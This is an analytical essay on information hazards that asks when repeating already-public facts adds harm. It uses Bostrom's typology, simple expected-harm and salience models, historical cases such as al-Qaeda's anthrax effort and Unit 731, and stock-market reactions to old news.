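# When public-domain information still causes harm: the effects of drawing attention to it and of how it is communicated

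## What counts as public, and why repeating it is usually thought harmless

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Journal editors, reporters, software engineers and officials face this risk when they decide whether to publish a security flaw, a worrying laboratory result or the details of a crime. Very often the material has already been published, and the person who wants to repeat it makes the already-public argument: anyone could have found it before, so repeating it does no harm. This argument has a long history and considerable merit, but it depends on an assumption about what other people know, which the people who use it seldom check.

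### The argument at its strongest

The argument dates back at least to the early 1850s, when some people worried that open discussion of faulty locks would teach burglars their trade. Tomlinson (1853), in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, answered that rogues "already know much more than we can teach them". He argued that dishonest people would be the first to use a lock's weakness anyway, so silence could only hurt the owners. He compared this worry to the alarm over an exposure of how London milkmen adulterated their milk. Timid readers feared that it would train new adulterators, but the milkmen already knew the tricks and only their customers learned anything.

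The modern version has the same structure. A determined attacker has a motive and plenty of time, and will find whatever there is to find. Defenders (homeowners, software users, voters, hospital managers) have no particular reason to look, so they learn of a weakness only when somebody tells them. Silence therefore harms defenders without hindering the attacker. On this view, repetition is more than harmless because it makes people safer by prompting repairs.

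Scientists and journalists have both defended publication by arguing that terrorists could easily find the information or work it out themselves. In 2005 US health officials objected to a journal article about the vulnerability of the milk supply. Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended publishing it because terrorists could find everything useful in it through "a simple Google search". *Censoring science won't make us any safer*, an opinion piece from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, also defended publication and pointed out that microbiological information was available everywhere from the internet to high school textbooks. Dallas Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, collected Alberts's defence and several others like it. A journalist who had described a loophole in airline screening wrote that any competent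 terrorist had "realized it a long time ago". Marvin Cetron, a futurist who publishes lists of possible plots, said of terrorists: "They will think of any attack we can". Boyd calls the defence "familiar, yet spurious".

There is evidence against that verdict. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, some US agencies curtailed public access to maps and overhead images, fearing that terrorists would use them to choose targets. A study of that policy, summarised in a brief from the research institute RAND (2004), found that the withdrawn data was not detailed or current enough to be of much use, and that an attacker could learn more by observing a site directly or by reading trade journals, textbooks and street maps. Attackers do read such material, and a captured al-Qaeda training manual that Boyd quotes states that public sources can supply at least 80% of what one needs to know about an enemy.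 Boyd also concedes that in the decade after 2001 commentators described weak points in many targets that terrorists did not exploit, and that several attacks were never copied although copying them would have been easy.

Boyd responds to this record by saying that people should judge the danger in advance, not by recent experience. That is a bit too convenient, since no evidence could then count against the fear of disclosure. A better answer is that ten years without incident are good evidence about common, modest harms but poor evidence about rare, severe ones. If a publication raised the yearly chance of a disaster from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, a decade without a disaster would be likely either way.

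The weak point of the argument is the word "determined", because some attackers don't already know the information. *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues for openness, objecting that secrecy prevents citizens from judging countermeasures and so keeps the countermeasures from improving. But it grants that secrecy also keeps attackers ignorant, especially "dumb" ones, who might never work out a vulnerability for themselves.

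### Six ways for information to do harm

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*. He restricts it to true information, leaves falsehoods aside, and counts the possibility of spreading the information as well as the act. He then distinguishes six modes in which information passes from one person to another, each with its own risk:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint.
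- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even when nobody supplies the details.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing people to an idea or fact that others have already published.
- A template hazard comes from offering an example to imitate, as a bad role model does.
- A signaling hazard comes from what an act of communication reveals about the person who performs it.
- An evocation hazard comes from the way someone presents the content.

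Most people think of dangerous knowledge as data and ideas, and the already-public argument is strongest for these, since one more copy of a blueprint that is in every library supplies nothing new. Drawing attention to public information can still help an adversary. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces an enormous search for a good one. Anyone who singles out a few especially potent options has done part of that search, even if every option was already in print. Defenders can do this unintentionally, because a public debate that concentrates on a country's worst vulnerabilities also gives adversaries a list of them, and a better debate makes that list more useful. Bostrom concludes that an idea's presence in the public domain does not make further discussion of it harmless. Further discussion can raise the idea's salience, meaning how readily it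 comes to mind compared with the alternatives.

Evocation can affect people who already know the fact. In Bostrom's example, a vivid account of an event can trigger psychological processes that stay dormant when someone reads about the same event in dry prose. The two accounts may contain the same facts but leave the reader in different states, so checking only whether the facts were public will miss the difference.

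All this establishes only that such harm is possible. Bostrom says he is cataloguing the ways information can cause harm, and he does not estimate how common or serious the harms are or compare them with the benefits. His typology therefore cannot prove that a particular repetition was dangerous.

### Publicly available and widely known

When people say that a fact "is public", they can mean that it is publicly available, so anyone who looks for it can find it, even if few people have looked, or that it is widely known, so most people who could use it already know it. The already-public argument usually uses evidence that a fact is available (it is on the internet) to conclude that nobody will learn anything from hearing it again, which follows only if the fact is widely known.

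There is a scale between the two, and at the bottom are filings and technical reports that anyone may consult but almost nobody does. Some of these are harder to get than others. Legal News (2011) reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency took down the electronic versions of risk management plans that industrial facilities had filed. The plans were in the public domain, but they had become harder to get.

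A specialist paper is more public. Hundreds or thousands of people have read and understood it, but outsiders would neither come across it nor see what follows from it. A news story is still more public, because it reaches people who were not looking for the information and generally explains why they should care. General knowledge is the most public, and repeating it tells practically nobody anything new.

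A fact can become more public without anyone discovering anything new. In 2018, researchers published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes that the feasibility of such work was "hardly a secret to anyone familiar with synthetic biology", since others had assembled far larger genomes. Most people would not have made the connection themselves, but news articles about the horsepox work spelled it out for them. Esvelt thinks each citation of a public hazard adds to a "tragedy of the commons", in which each link seems nearly harmless to the person who adds it, but together the links put dangerous details within everyone's reach. He therefore left the citations out of his own paragraph on the subject.

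Official rules have tended to ignore how widely read public information is. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes a US presidential directive of 1985 that left fundamental research either open or classified, with "nothing in between". Such a rule is easy to apply, but it treats information in an unread archive the same as information on a newspaper's front page.

### Added harm

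The useful question about a repetition is how much difference it makes. Added harm is the expected harm if someone repeats the information, minus the expected harm if they do not:

$$\text{added harm} = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{repeat}] - E[\text{harm} \mid \text{do not repeat}]$$

"Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel (2010) observe that policymakers usually justify secrecy by saying that sharing anything that could help terrorists is dangerous. They call this answer incomplete, and it is, because a fact can be useful to terrorists and still add nothing if they already have it. "It was public" is also incomplete, because it describes the expected harm without repetition and leaves out the expected harm with it. If repeating a fact leads people to fix the weakness, the expected harm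 with repetition falls, and the added harm can be negative, as Tomlinson believed it was for locks.

A little algebra shows where added harm can come from. Let $k$ be the number of people who would misuse a fact and have it in mind, $q$ the chance that each of them causes an incident, and $d$ the damage per incident. Expected harm is then $kqd$. If a repetition moves $k$ from $k_0$ to $k_1$ and $q$ from $q_0$ to $q_1$, and leaves $d$ alone, then

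$$\text{added harm} = d\,[(k_1 - k_0)\,q_0 + k_1\,(q_1 - q_0)].$$

The term in $k_1 - k_0$ is the harm from reaching new people, and the term in $q_1 - q_0$ is the harm from changing what people do with something they know.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people would misuse a fact if it occurred to them, and that each person who has it in mind has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an incident. If ten of them have read it in a specialist journal, the expected number of incidents is 0.01. A news story that brings the ten up to 200 raises that number to 0.2, adding 0.19. If 950 of them already have the fact in mind and a repetition reaches ten more, the expected number is much higher, at 0.96, but the repetition has added only 0.01, so the already-public argument is nearly right. But if the repetition reaches nobody new and is stirring enough to make each of the 950 twice as likely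 to act, it adds 0.95, far more than the news story did. Repeating even a widely known fact can therefore do harm by making people more likely to act on it.

The calculation overstates the case for caution in one respect, because it treats people who learn the fact from publicity as being as dangerous as those who found it themselves. Someone who needed a newspaper to think of an attack may well lack the skill to carry it out, which would make the first term smaller. How much smaller depends on how much skill the attack requires.

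### Swire's model and the question of who already knows

In 2004 Peter Swire, then a law professor at Ohio State University, tried to say when disclosure helps attackers more than it helps defenders. He began with two contradictory slogans, the computer-security rule that there is no security through obscurity and the wartime warning that loose lips sink ships. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to a mailing list of security researchers, Swire (2004) wrote that both "are often wrong". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a synopsis of his article, gives two variables: how far a disclosure alerts attackers to something they would otherwise have missed, and how far it improves the defence, by teaching defenders how to fix a weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Each can be low or high, which gives four cases.

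| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

In the military case, a commander can tell friend from foe and order the defenders to act, so telling the world mainly helps the enemy. In the open-source case (software whose code anyone can read), many strangers depend on the product, nobody can warn only the friendly ones, and outside reviewers find faults. Information sharing, as between the FBI and the CIA, covers facts that would greatly help both attackers and defenders. In the remaining case, the public domain, disclosure does little for anyone because the information has already reached everyone it could help.

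So for its public-domain case, the model assumes what someone using the already-public argument needs to show. The model also exposes a problem in the strong version of the argument, which holds that attackers already have the fact and that the public urgently needs to hear it. Those claims belong to the model's open-source case. If everyone already knew a fact, defenders would know it too, and repeating it would do as little good as harm. Both claims can be true only where attackers search much harder than defenders do, which is plausible for professional burglars and householders but less so for an angry teenager and a large company's security department.

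Swire did not assume that attackers already know what they would learn from a disclosure. He argued that secrecy works best against a first attack and becomes less effective when attackers can probe a defence easily and repeatedly, learning from each attempt, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. In *Security & Obscurity*, another message to the same list, Swire (2004) named the number of attacks and the communication among attackers as variables that "tilt heavily toward openness" in networked computing. He also compared the open-source position to the strong form of the efficient-market hypothesis in finance, which holds that prices already reflect all information, public or private. He suggested that people who say disclosing a flaw never helps attackers are implicitly assuming that outsiders know everything relevant.

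Adam Shostack, a security specialist, thought this comparison was wrong. In *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he proposed three markets for information: a public one, a restricted one in which approved organisations share warnings, and an underground one among attackers. An open-source advocate need only believe that attackers already know enough for their purposes, so that a public announcement gives them no further help. Shostack added that it is hard to tell how good the underground market is. He worried that Swire's variable for how much an attacker learns from each attempt is similarly hard to estimate, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions.

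Swire replied in the comments that if attackers need only enough information to start experimenting, they are closer to full knowledge than he had allowed, which leaves less reason for secrecy. That seems right for attackers who are able to experiment, but the size of the underground market is still unsettled, and attackers vary a lot. Unlike a share price, which every trader can see at once, one criminal group's knowledge of a flaw may never reach another group.

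### Whose ignorance counts

People who study catastrophic risks have argued over the same issue online. One of them held that discussing public knowledge is not an information hazard, and that the attention hazard also disappears once a subject has been covered extensively. This person added that a fact very similar to a published one adds little, that so much dangerous material is already in print that the world may be nearly saturated with it, and that an idea a layperson can think up in a day is probably obvious to experts. Another of the arguments was that some ideas will soon come out anyway, from speakers who care less about prevention.

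Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, disagreed with almost all of it. He argued that many plausible bad actors are unsophisticated and could pick up ideas from others that they would never have reached alone. He therefore wanted people to judge novelty by what a relatively uninformed bad actor would know rather than an expert, so drawing attention to something buried in the scientific literature would count as a disclosure. He saw no reason to be confident that things could not get worse. Even when somebody else would soon publish an idea, he thought delay was usually worthwhile unless publication was truly imminent. He added that the people who can reduce a given biological risk are generally few and easy to identify, so telling them directly keeps most of the benefit. Lewis also pointed out that nobody can take a disclosure back. Another participant answered that staying silent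 can also do irreversible harm, because insecure programming habits that an early warning might have prevented become very expensive to replace once everyone has adopted them.

The published version of Lewis's position is more conditional. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, ask whether information gives a significant capacity to cause harm "over what is already widely available", which is close to asking about added harm. They accept that people can share easily discovered hazards widely if the likely misusers are a few highly sophisticated actors, who probably have them or soon will. But publicising even an easy discovery can be risky when the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have made it unaided. The dispute then depends on facts about particular audiences. Someone who says "it was public" needs to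 say who already knew, and the answer for a flaw that only a state could exploit will differ from the answer for one that an unskilled person could.

### How the argument can fail

Even when a fact was publicly available beforehand, repeating it could add harm in several ways:

- It can direct an attacker to an option they had overlooked, as a 1999 al-Qaeda memo that Boyd quotes suggests.
- It can create common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, and so lead people to act together.
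- It can amount to compilation, bringing separately harmless public facts together so that they reveal more than each does alone.
- It can save attackers time and skill before defenders have made repairs, a danger that software researchers try to limit by coordinated disclosure, telling the maker privately first.
- It can confirm what people doubted: as FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, reports, a US appeals court said that official acknowledgment of an already public fact may itself be "new information that could cause damage to the national security".
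- It can set off an attempt at suppression that spreads the information further, which people call the Streisand effect.
- It can present a familiar fact in a way that moves someone to act on it.

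## How attention narrows an attacker's search

Bostrom's attention hazard depends on attackers not having time to examine every way of doing harm. A public discussion that keeps returning to one option may therefore change which option they examine.

### From a long list to a short one

Before attempting an attack, an attacker has to think of the option or come across it, then decide that it is worth the reading time and perhaps money needed to investigate it. Public concern mostly affects these early steps. When an official tells a television audience which attack the government fears most, the official passes on the result of a search that specialists have already done, with better information than most attackers could get. This expert ranking is useful to an attacker even without any technical detail. Lewis and colleagues see the same effect in public disputes over whether a scientific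 paper should have been published, because bad actors can learn from the outcry which approaches people consider particularly dangerous.

However, experts may base this ranking on how bad the outcome would be or how poorly defended the target is, rather than on what an attacker has the skills to carry out. An official asking for money also has a reason to dwell on the most frightening case. A public list of fears can therefore steer an attacker towards a dreadful attack that is far beyond their abilities.

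### An illustrative model

The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. An attacker has 200 options, of which one is dangerous and the other 199 would come to nothing, and has time for one careful look. The chance of picking any option is its share of the total salience. If each rival has a salience of 1 and the dangerous option has a salience of $w$, the chance that the attacker examines the dangerous one is

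$$p = \frac{w}{w + 199}.$$

When all the options are equally salient, $w$ is 1 and the chance is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If public discussion makes the dangerous option 50 times as salient as each rival, the chance rises to 50/249, or about 20%. The attacker is then about forty times as likely to pick the dangerous option, despite being no cleverer and having no new technical information.

The effect is smaller for options that are already well known. At a salience of 2,000, the attacker picks the dangerous option 91% of the time, and doubling its salience raises that only to 95%.

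| Salience before | Salience after | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 140 | 280 | 41% | 58% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 91% | 95% |

Doubling has little absolute effect on a very obscure option, because it starts near zero. It has the most effect on an option that is half-known and already competes for the attacker's time. The discussions to worry about are therefore those that make an obscure option many times better known, as a front-page story can, and those that draw more attention to an option attackers were already half considering.

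The effect of salience depends on how many options an attacker is patient enough to examine. An attacker who can examine 20 different options will find the dangerous one 10% of the time if all are equally salient, and about 99% of the time if it is 50 times as salient as each of the others. An attacker who can examine all 200 will find it either way, so the already-public argument is right about this "determined attacker". An attacker who can search quickly can also examine more options, although AI agents that find a software flaw from a rumour suggest that even a fast searcher benefits from a hint.

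Examining an option isn't the same as carrying it out. The chance of an incident is

$$p \times a \times s,$$

where $a$ is the chance that an attacker who has examined the option attempts it, and $s$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. If $a$ is one in ten and $s$ is one in a hundred, the jump from 0.5% to 20% raises the chance of an incident from 5 in a million to about 200 in a million. If the attacker has no chance of succeeding, it stays at zero however much attention the option gets.

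The model also assumes that the other 199 options are harmless, when a real attacker may be giving up a workable plan to chase a famous one. Let $h$ be the expected harm from an attacker who settles on the publicised option, and $r$ the average expected harm from one who settles on something else. If publicity moves $p$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$, then

$$\text{added harm} = (p_1 - p_0)(h - r).$$

This is negative when the publicised option is worse, from the attacker's point of view, than what they would otherwise have done.

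The salience figure is the weakest part of this analysis. Fifty is an arbitrary number, and the model gives no way to measure how much a speech or an article would change it. Attackers also don't choose at random. Their training, their habits and the opinions of their comrades could make them much less responsive to the news than the formula implies.

### The message from Kabul

The best-known evidence that attackers do respond is an April 15, 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later Osama bin Laden's deputy and successor, to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee.

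The document came to light by accident when Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter covering the war in Afghanistan in 2001, bought two used computers for $1,100 to replace a smashed laptop. According to ArtsJournal (2004), which quotes Cullison's account in The Atlantic, thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell, and al-Zawahiri had been the main user of the desktop machine. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that a US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used a computer the newspaper bought. An early Fox News story, *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, also described one memo from the machine as "apparently written by" al-Zawahiri. The document's provenance is decent, considering that it passed through a thief and a dealer.

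René Pita, a Spanish military chemist, and Rohan Gunaratna, a terrorism researcher, quote the message in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Al-Zawahiri told Atif that he had read most of a book about chemical and biological weapons and found it useful. The enemy had been thinking about such weapons since before the First World War, he wrote, yet al-Qaeda noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". In his account, Western warnings had "repeatedly" stressed how simple the weapons were to produce. He considered them no less destructive than nuclear weapons. He thought that finding a specialist was the quickest and cheapest way forward, but wanted al-Qaeda to search on its own in the meantime. The book had led him to scientific articles and general books, and he asked Atif to find someone who could obtain them.

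Al-Zawahiri was a doctor, so he almost certainly knew that germs kill people before any American official mentioned it, but he seems not to have thought of disease as something al-Qaeda might use. The literature he later asked for was also publicly available. If he described his own thinking correctly, the warnings drew his attention to the subject and he looked for information afterwards, which is the order of events assumed in the search model.

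The programme that followed began in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Harmouch (2025) reports in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that al-Qaeda had paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. The group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who travelled to Europe and wrote back that he had failed to obtain either a disease-causing strain of anthrax or the vaccines, and that he needed more money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, took over in Kandahar and worked there until the American invasion of October 2001 ended the work. Nobody ever carried out an attack with anything the programme made.

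Sources disagree about how close al-Qaeda came to a weapon. A US presidential commission on intelligence concluded in 2005 that the programme had been "extensive, well-organized" and further along than analysts had believed before the war. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* also mentions reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of a dangerous agent, but notes remaining questions about their reliability. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, said in an account carried by the Deccan Herald that al-Qaeda did acquire deadly strains but had apparently not turned them into a weapon. Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda had the technical capability and that pressure from the United States stopped it.

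Ahmed's letters are the strongest evidence, because he was reporting his own failure to the man who was paying him. They don't show what Sufaat achieved afterwards. Still, even the people who take the programme most seriously don't describe a finished weapon, and the commission judged that intelligence agencies had been right before the war that al-Qaeda's ability to cause mass casualties was limited. In the model, attention can only lead an attacker to examine an option and attempt it. Al-Qaeda did both, but produced nothing it could use in the two and a half years available.

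### Attention and the claim that it was easy

Al-Zawahiri wrote that the enemy kept saying these weapons were simple to make from materials that were easy to get. Talking about the weapons at all raises the chance that an attacker examines them, $p$. Saying that they are easy to make raises the chance that the attacker then attempts them, $a$. An official could do the first without the second, for instance by describing biological weapons as terrible and almost impossible for a small group to make. That would still draw attention to the weapons, but it would give the listener much less reason to attempt them.

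The claim of ease was also largely wrong, at least for groups like al-Qaeda. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and a great deal of money, but Pita and Gunaratna report that it obtained only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it excludes any part of al-Qaeda's interest that came from the false promise of ease. The message is therefore evidence about what happens when officials both draw attention to a weapon and exaggerate how easy it is, and we can't tell from it how much effect the attention alone would have had.

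Al-Zawahiri did not name the officials. Pita and Gunaratna think he may have meant William Cohen, the US secretary of defense, who appeared on television in November 1997 with a bag of sugar to show how little anthrax he said it would take to kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of that appearance was allegedly found in Afghanistan. Cohen is a plausible but loose match, because the broadcast came 17 months before the message and "repeatedly" fits a long run of warnings better than a single programme. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said instead that Aum's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway had awakened al-Qaeda's interest. If Tenet was right, attention still prompted that interest, but it came from news of an attack, which a free press could hardly have left out.

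One could argue that the exaggeration was useful because it led al-Qaeda to waste time. Figures from Peter Bergen, a writer on terrorism, in CTC Sentinel (2026) seem to support this. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. Bruce Ivins, one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States, killed five with the anthrax letters of 2001. An unskilled attacker who chooses biological weapons over guns will probably kill fewer people, which is the case where $h$ is smaller than $r$.

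But al-Qaeda gave up nothing for its anthrax programme. It spent a few thousand dollars on the programme and still carried out the September 11 attacks. A diversion saves lives only if the attacker has so little time or money that one plan displaces another. And $h$ averages over outcomes that include a small chance of catastrophe, so a record of failures can make it look lower than it is.

### The Geneva Protocol and Shiro Ishii

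The other, older case that people cite is Japan's biological weapons programme, which killed thousands of people. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Lewis and colleagues write that Japan learned from this public repudiation that Western powers thought biological weapons were useful, and was inspired to develop and use its own. The programme's central figure was Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who led Unit 731, Japan's biological warfare unit in occupied Manchuria.

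If true, this would be striking, because the people drawing attention to the weapon were trying to get rid of it. Pilch and Pomper (2020), in *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era*, give a fuller version of Ishii's reasoning. While the Geneva talks were still under way, he recognised that Japan would probably gain from having these weapons if the world opposed them, and especially if it banned them. He also noted that they needed no iron or other raw materials that were hard for Japan to acquire, and that they would probably cost far less than conventional arms.

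A ban can draw an officer's attention to a weapon by suggesting that foreign experts consider it powerful, which moves it up his list of options. It can also create an advantage for whoever ignores it, since rivals who obey will be less ready to fight the same way. That incentive doesn't depend on attention, and would exist even if every officer had been thinking about germ warfare for years. The treaty's terms strengthened the incentive. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) describes the treaty as a prohibition on use, so a government could develop and store the weapons without breaking it, and Japan did not ratify the treaty until 1970. Cost and raw materials are unrelated to the treaty.

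The evidence for what Ishii thought is thin. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, writes only that "it is said" that the signing of the Protocol first convinced him. Tsuneishi studied the subject for about thirty years and is Japan's leading specialist in it, so his caution matters. The oldest official document about Unit 731 that he knows of dates from 1936, eleven years after the treaty. Neither he nor Pilch and Pomper quote anything Ishii wrote in the 1920s. Carus (2017), in *A Short History of Biological Warfare*, warns that parts of this history are unknowable because people deliberately destroyed the records.

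Ishii could also have got the idea from many other sources. Carus recounts that Germany organised a campaign of biological sabotage during the First World War. In 1924 the League of Nations finished a report on future chemical and bacteriological threats. The Soviet Union began a programme in the 1920s, and the United States, Britain and Canada all had programmes during the Second World War, although these governments had very different attitudes to the treaty. Ishii had a doctorate in microbiology and spent two years visiting American and European research facilities before he set up his laboratory in 1932, so he probably did not need a treaty to think of germ warfare. The treaty may have helped him persuade his superiors, but that is a guess.

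In 1941 Ishii reported to a senior officer that deliberately spreading disease was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". Pilch and Pomper conclude that his programme never produced a reliable weapon, and in 1942 it killed some 1,700 of Japan's own soldiers. Yet by their conservative estimate its experiments killed more than 10,000 prisoners, and its use in the field killed many more people, possibly several hundred thousand. It would therefore be wrong to assume that an attacker who lacks skill will do no harm.

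### Experts who had never thought of it

Al-Zawahiri had the motive but lacked the skill. Fabio Urbina and colleagues had the skill. They worked with Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that used AI to look for safe new drugs. In a 2022 paper, they wrote that they had not considered how someone might misuse their system until a conference invited them to speak on that subject.

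When they did consider it, their system took only hours to propose thousands of potentially highly toxic compounds. Bergen describes the arrangement as a contract from the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, rather than an invitation to speak. Either way, the question came from outsiders whose job was defence.

This is good evidence for one step in the argument, that a group of experts can have all the knowledge and equipment a harmful idea needs and still not think of it until somebody asks. It is much weaker evidence about attackers. Urbina and colleagues had no reason to look for poisons until a conference prompted them to, whereas someone who wants to poison people starts with that question.

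The result was also further from a weapon than it may sound. Bergen repeats a caution from the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin that chemicals on a list may be impossible to make, unstable or ineffective. Cronin pointed out that drug companies search in the same way and find very few usable products among millions of candidates.

### Attackers who would have looked anyway

People usually treat al-Zawahiri's message as a confession, and in some respects it is stronger evidence than one, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to embarrass the Americans. But he was also arguing for a new programme, and saying that the enemy feared it would have helped his case whether or not that fear gave him the idea. People can also be wrong about where their ideas came from.

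His statement is hard to take literally in any case. Pita and Gunaratna report that the structure al-Qaeda set up in the early 1990s included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, and that bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. According to another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, members of the group stepped up chemical and biological work after the move from Sudan to Afghanistan in 1996. In a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Mowatt-Larssen suggests that al-Qaeda probably wanted anthrax as another way to get the effect of a nuclear bomb, because it doubted it could get one. An organisation already looking for ways to kill on that scale would very likely have turned to biological weapons eventually.

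That weakens the claim that American warnings caused the programme, but they may still have brought it forward. A delay can matter a lot. The anthrax work ran from 1999 until the invasion in October 2001. If al-Zawahiri had become interested two and a half years later, he would have had no laboratory in Kandahar. Nobody could have known this in 1997, and a delay might equally have pushed the work into a period when al-Qaeda was better at hiding it.

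These cases are also well known because writers on information hazards repeat examples that fit their argument. A fair test would include the people who heard the same warnings and did nothing, but they are hard to count because they leave no memos. Cohen spoke on national television, so a great many people who hated the United States could have learned what he said. The test should also include Boyd's record of publicised weak points that terrorists never exploited.

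Bergen's history of the years after 2001 is the closest thing to a count. Public alarm about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction was intense and helped to start a war. Militants responded to some extent. Al-Qaeda in Iraq used chlorine, the Islamic State made mustard gas, and police caught people pursuing the poison ricin in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025. These efforts killed few people, and none of the three ricin suspects used the poison on anyone. Over the same period, terrorists killed far more people with guns and vehicles. Bergen cites the researchers Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who point out that terrorists typically favour accessible, reliable technologies.

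The interest in ricin looks like an effect of salience, since people keep choosing a notorious poison with a poor track record. It could also reflect the wide availability of its source plant, and three cases are too few to separate the two explanations. The record shows fairly clearly that lack of skill has held back small groups pursuing exotic weapons much more than lack of attention has. More publicity raised $p$ and perhaps $a$, but $s$ stayed close to zero.

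If an attack needs no skill, because the target has merely been overlooked or the tactic is simple, $s$ is high and almost any increase in $p$ from attention would lead to a nearly proportionate increase in harm. The famous cases involve anthrax and nerve gas, which require skill, so they are among the attacks where drawing attention was least likely to get anyone killed. That skill barrier may not last. Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways earlier militants couldn't. If so, a warning like Cohen's would carry more risk now than it did in 1997.

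## Old news in financial markets and bank runs

Reactions to old news are easier to measure in financial markets than in cases like William Cohen's warning about anthrax, where nobody can count the people who heard it and did nothing. A share price reflects the decisions of everyone who trades, and researchers know the day a fact first appeared in print. If a newspaper repeats the fact months later, they can see within minutes whether investors reacted and by how much, and compare the share with others that the story didn't mention.

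Finance has a version of the already-public argument. A weaker form of the efficient-market hypothesis than the one Swire had in mind holds only that prices reflect all public information. If it is right, a story that merely repeats published facts should not move the price. Traders make a living by keeping up with published information, so if old news still surprises them, it is hard to believe that attackers already know everything they could have looked up.

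### A cancer story on the front page

In November 1997 the Harvard researcher Judah Folkman reported in *Nature* that the drug endostatin had made several kinds of tumour in mice almost disappear. EntreMed, a small company in Maryland, held the licence. Its shares rose 28% to $15.25 on the news, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, but interest soon faded, and on Friday, May 1, 1998 they closed at about $12. That Sunday the New York Times put endostatin and a related drug on its front page. On Monday the shares reached $85 and closed at $51.81, more than four times Friday's price.

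Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev made this case well known among economists in a 2001 paper. According to *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009), the findings had appeared in Nature and in a less prominent New York Times article more than five months earlier. Huberman and Regev concluded that share prices can move when old news that many investors had overlooked receives "enthusiastic public attention". EntreMed's chief financial officer gave a similar explanation on the day, saying that the new article had made more people aware of the research and that there were no new findings.

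The enthusiasm spread to other companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity* describes how shares in Sugen, which was testing a similar drug, rose 20% in a day, with more than a million traded instead of the usual 72,000. Techniclone's product worked on a different principle and had never been tried on a patient. The company put out a press release two days after the front-page story, and its share price tripled.

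The front-page story did more than repeat old news, however. It quoted the Nobel-winning biologist James Watson as saying that Folkman "is going to cure cancer in two years", and the director of the National Cancer Institute as saying that getting the drugs into clinical trials was his top priority. Even an investor who already knew about the mouse results could reasonably have valued EntreMed more highly after reading those quotes. Watson then wrote to the newspaper to deny having made the prediction, though he called the research "a remarkable step forward". One analyst blamed the jump in the share price on the phrase "cure for cancer", which would make the jump partly an effect of wording.

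By that Friday, Watson had disowned the quotation, and other newspapers had pointed out that rival companies were already testing similar drugs on patients. The shares still closed at $33.25, almost three times their price a week earlier, so the quotation can't easily explain the whole rise. The director's remark still stood and may explain some of the rest.

Fedyk (2024) tested the effect of prominence more cleanly in *Front‐Page News*, using the Bloomberg terminal, a news and data service for professional traders. Some articles there got a front-page position and others did not, for reasons unrelated to their importance. In the first ten minutes, front-page articles produced 240% more trading and 176% larger price movements than equally important articles that were not on the front page. The reaction to the other articles eventually caught up. Prominence alone evidently has a large effect,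 mainly on how soon people react. That fits the more modest reading of al-Zawahiri's message, that American warnings only made al-Qaeda take an interest sooner. But Fedyk's articles were already available to people whose job was to read them. A finding in a specialist journal may take far longer to reach the people who could use it, if it reaches them at all.

### How investors treat repeats in general

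Economists remember EntreMed because the reaction was so extreme, but it is only one company. *All the News That's Fit to Reprint* (Tetlock, 2011) looked at stories about firms in general and scored each story's staleness by how closely its text resembled the previous ten stories about the same firm. Share prices responded less to stale stories than to fresh ones, so the already-public argument is partly right that investors discount old news.

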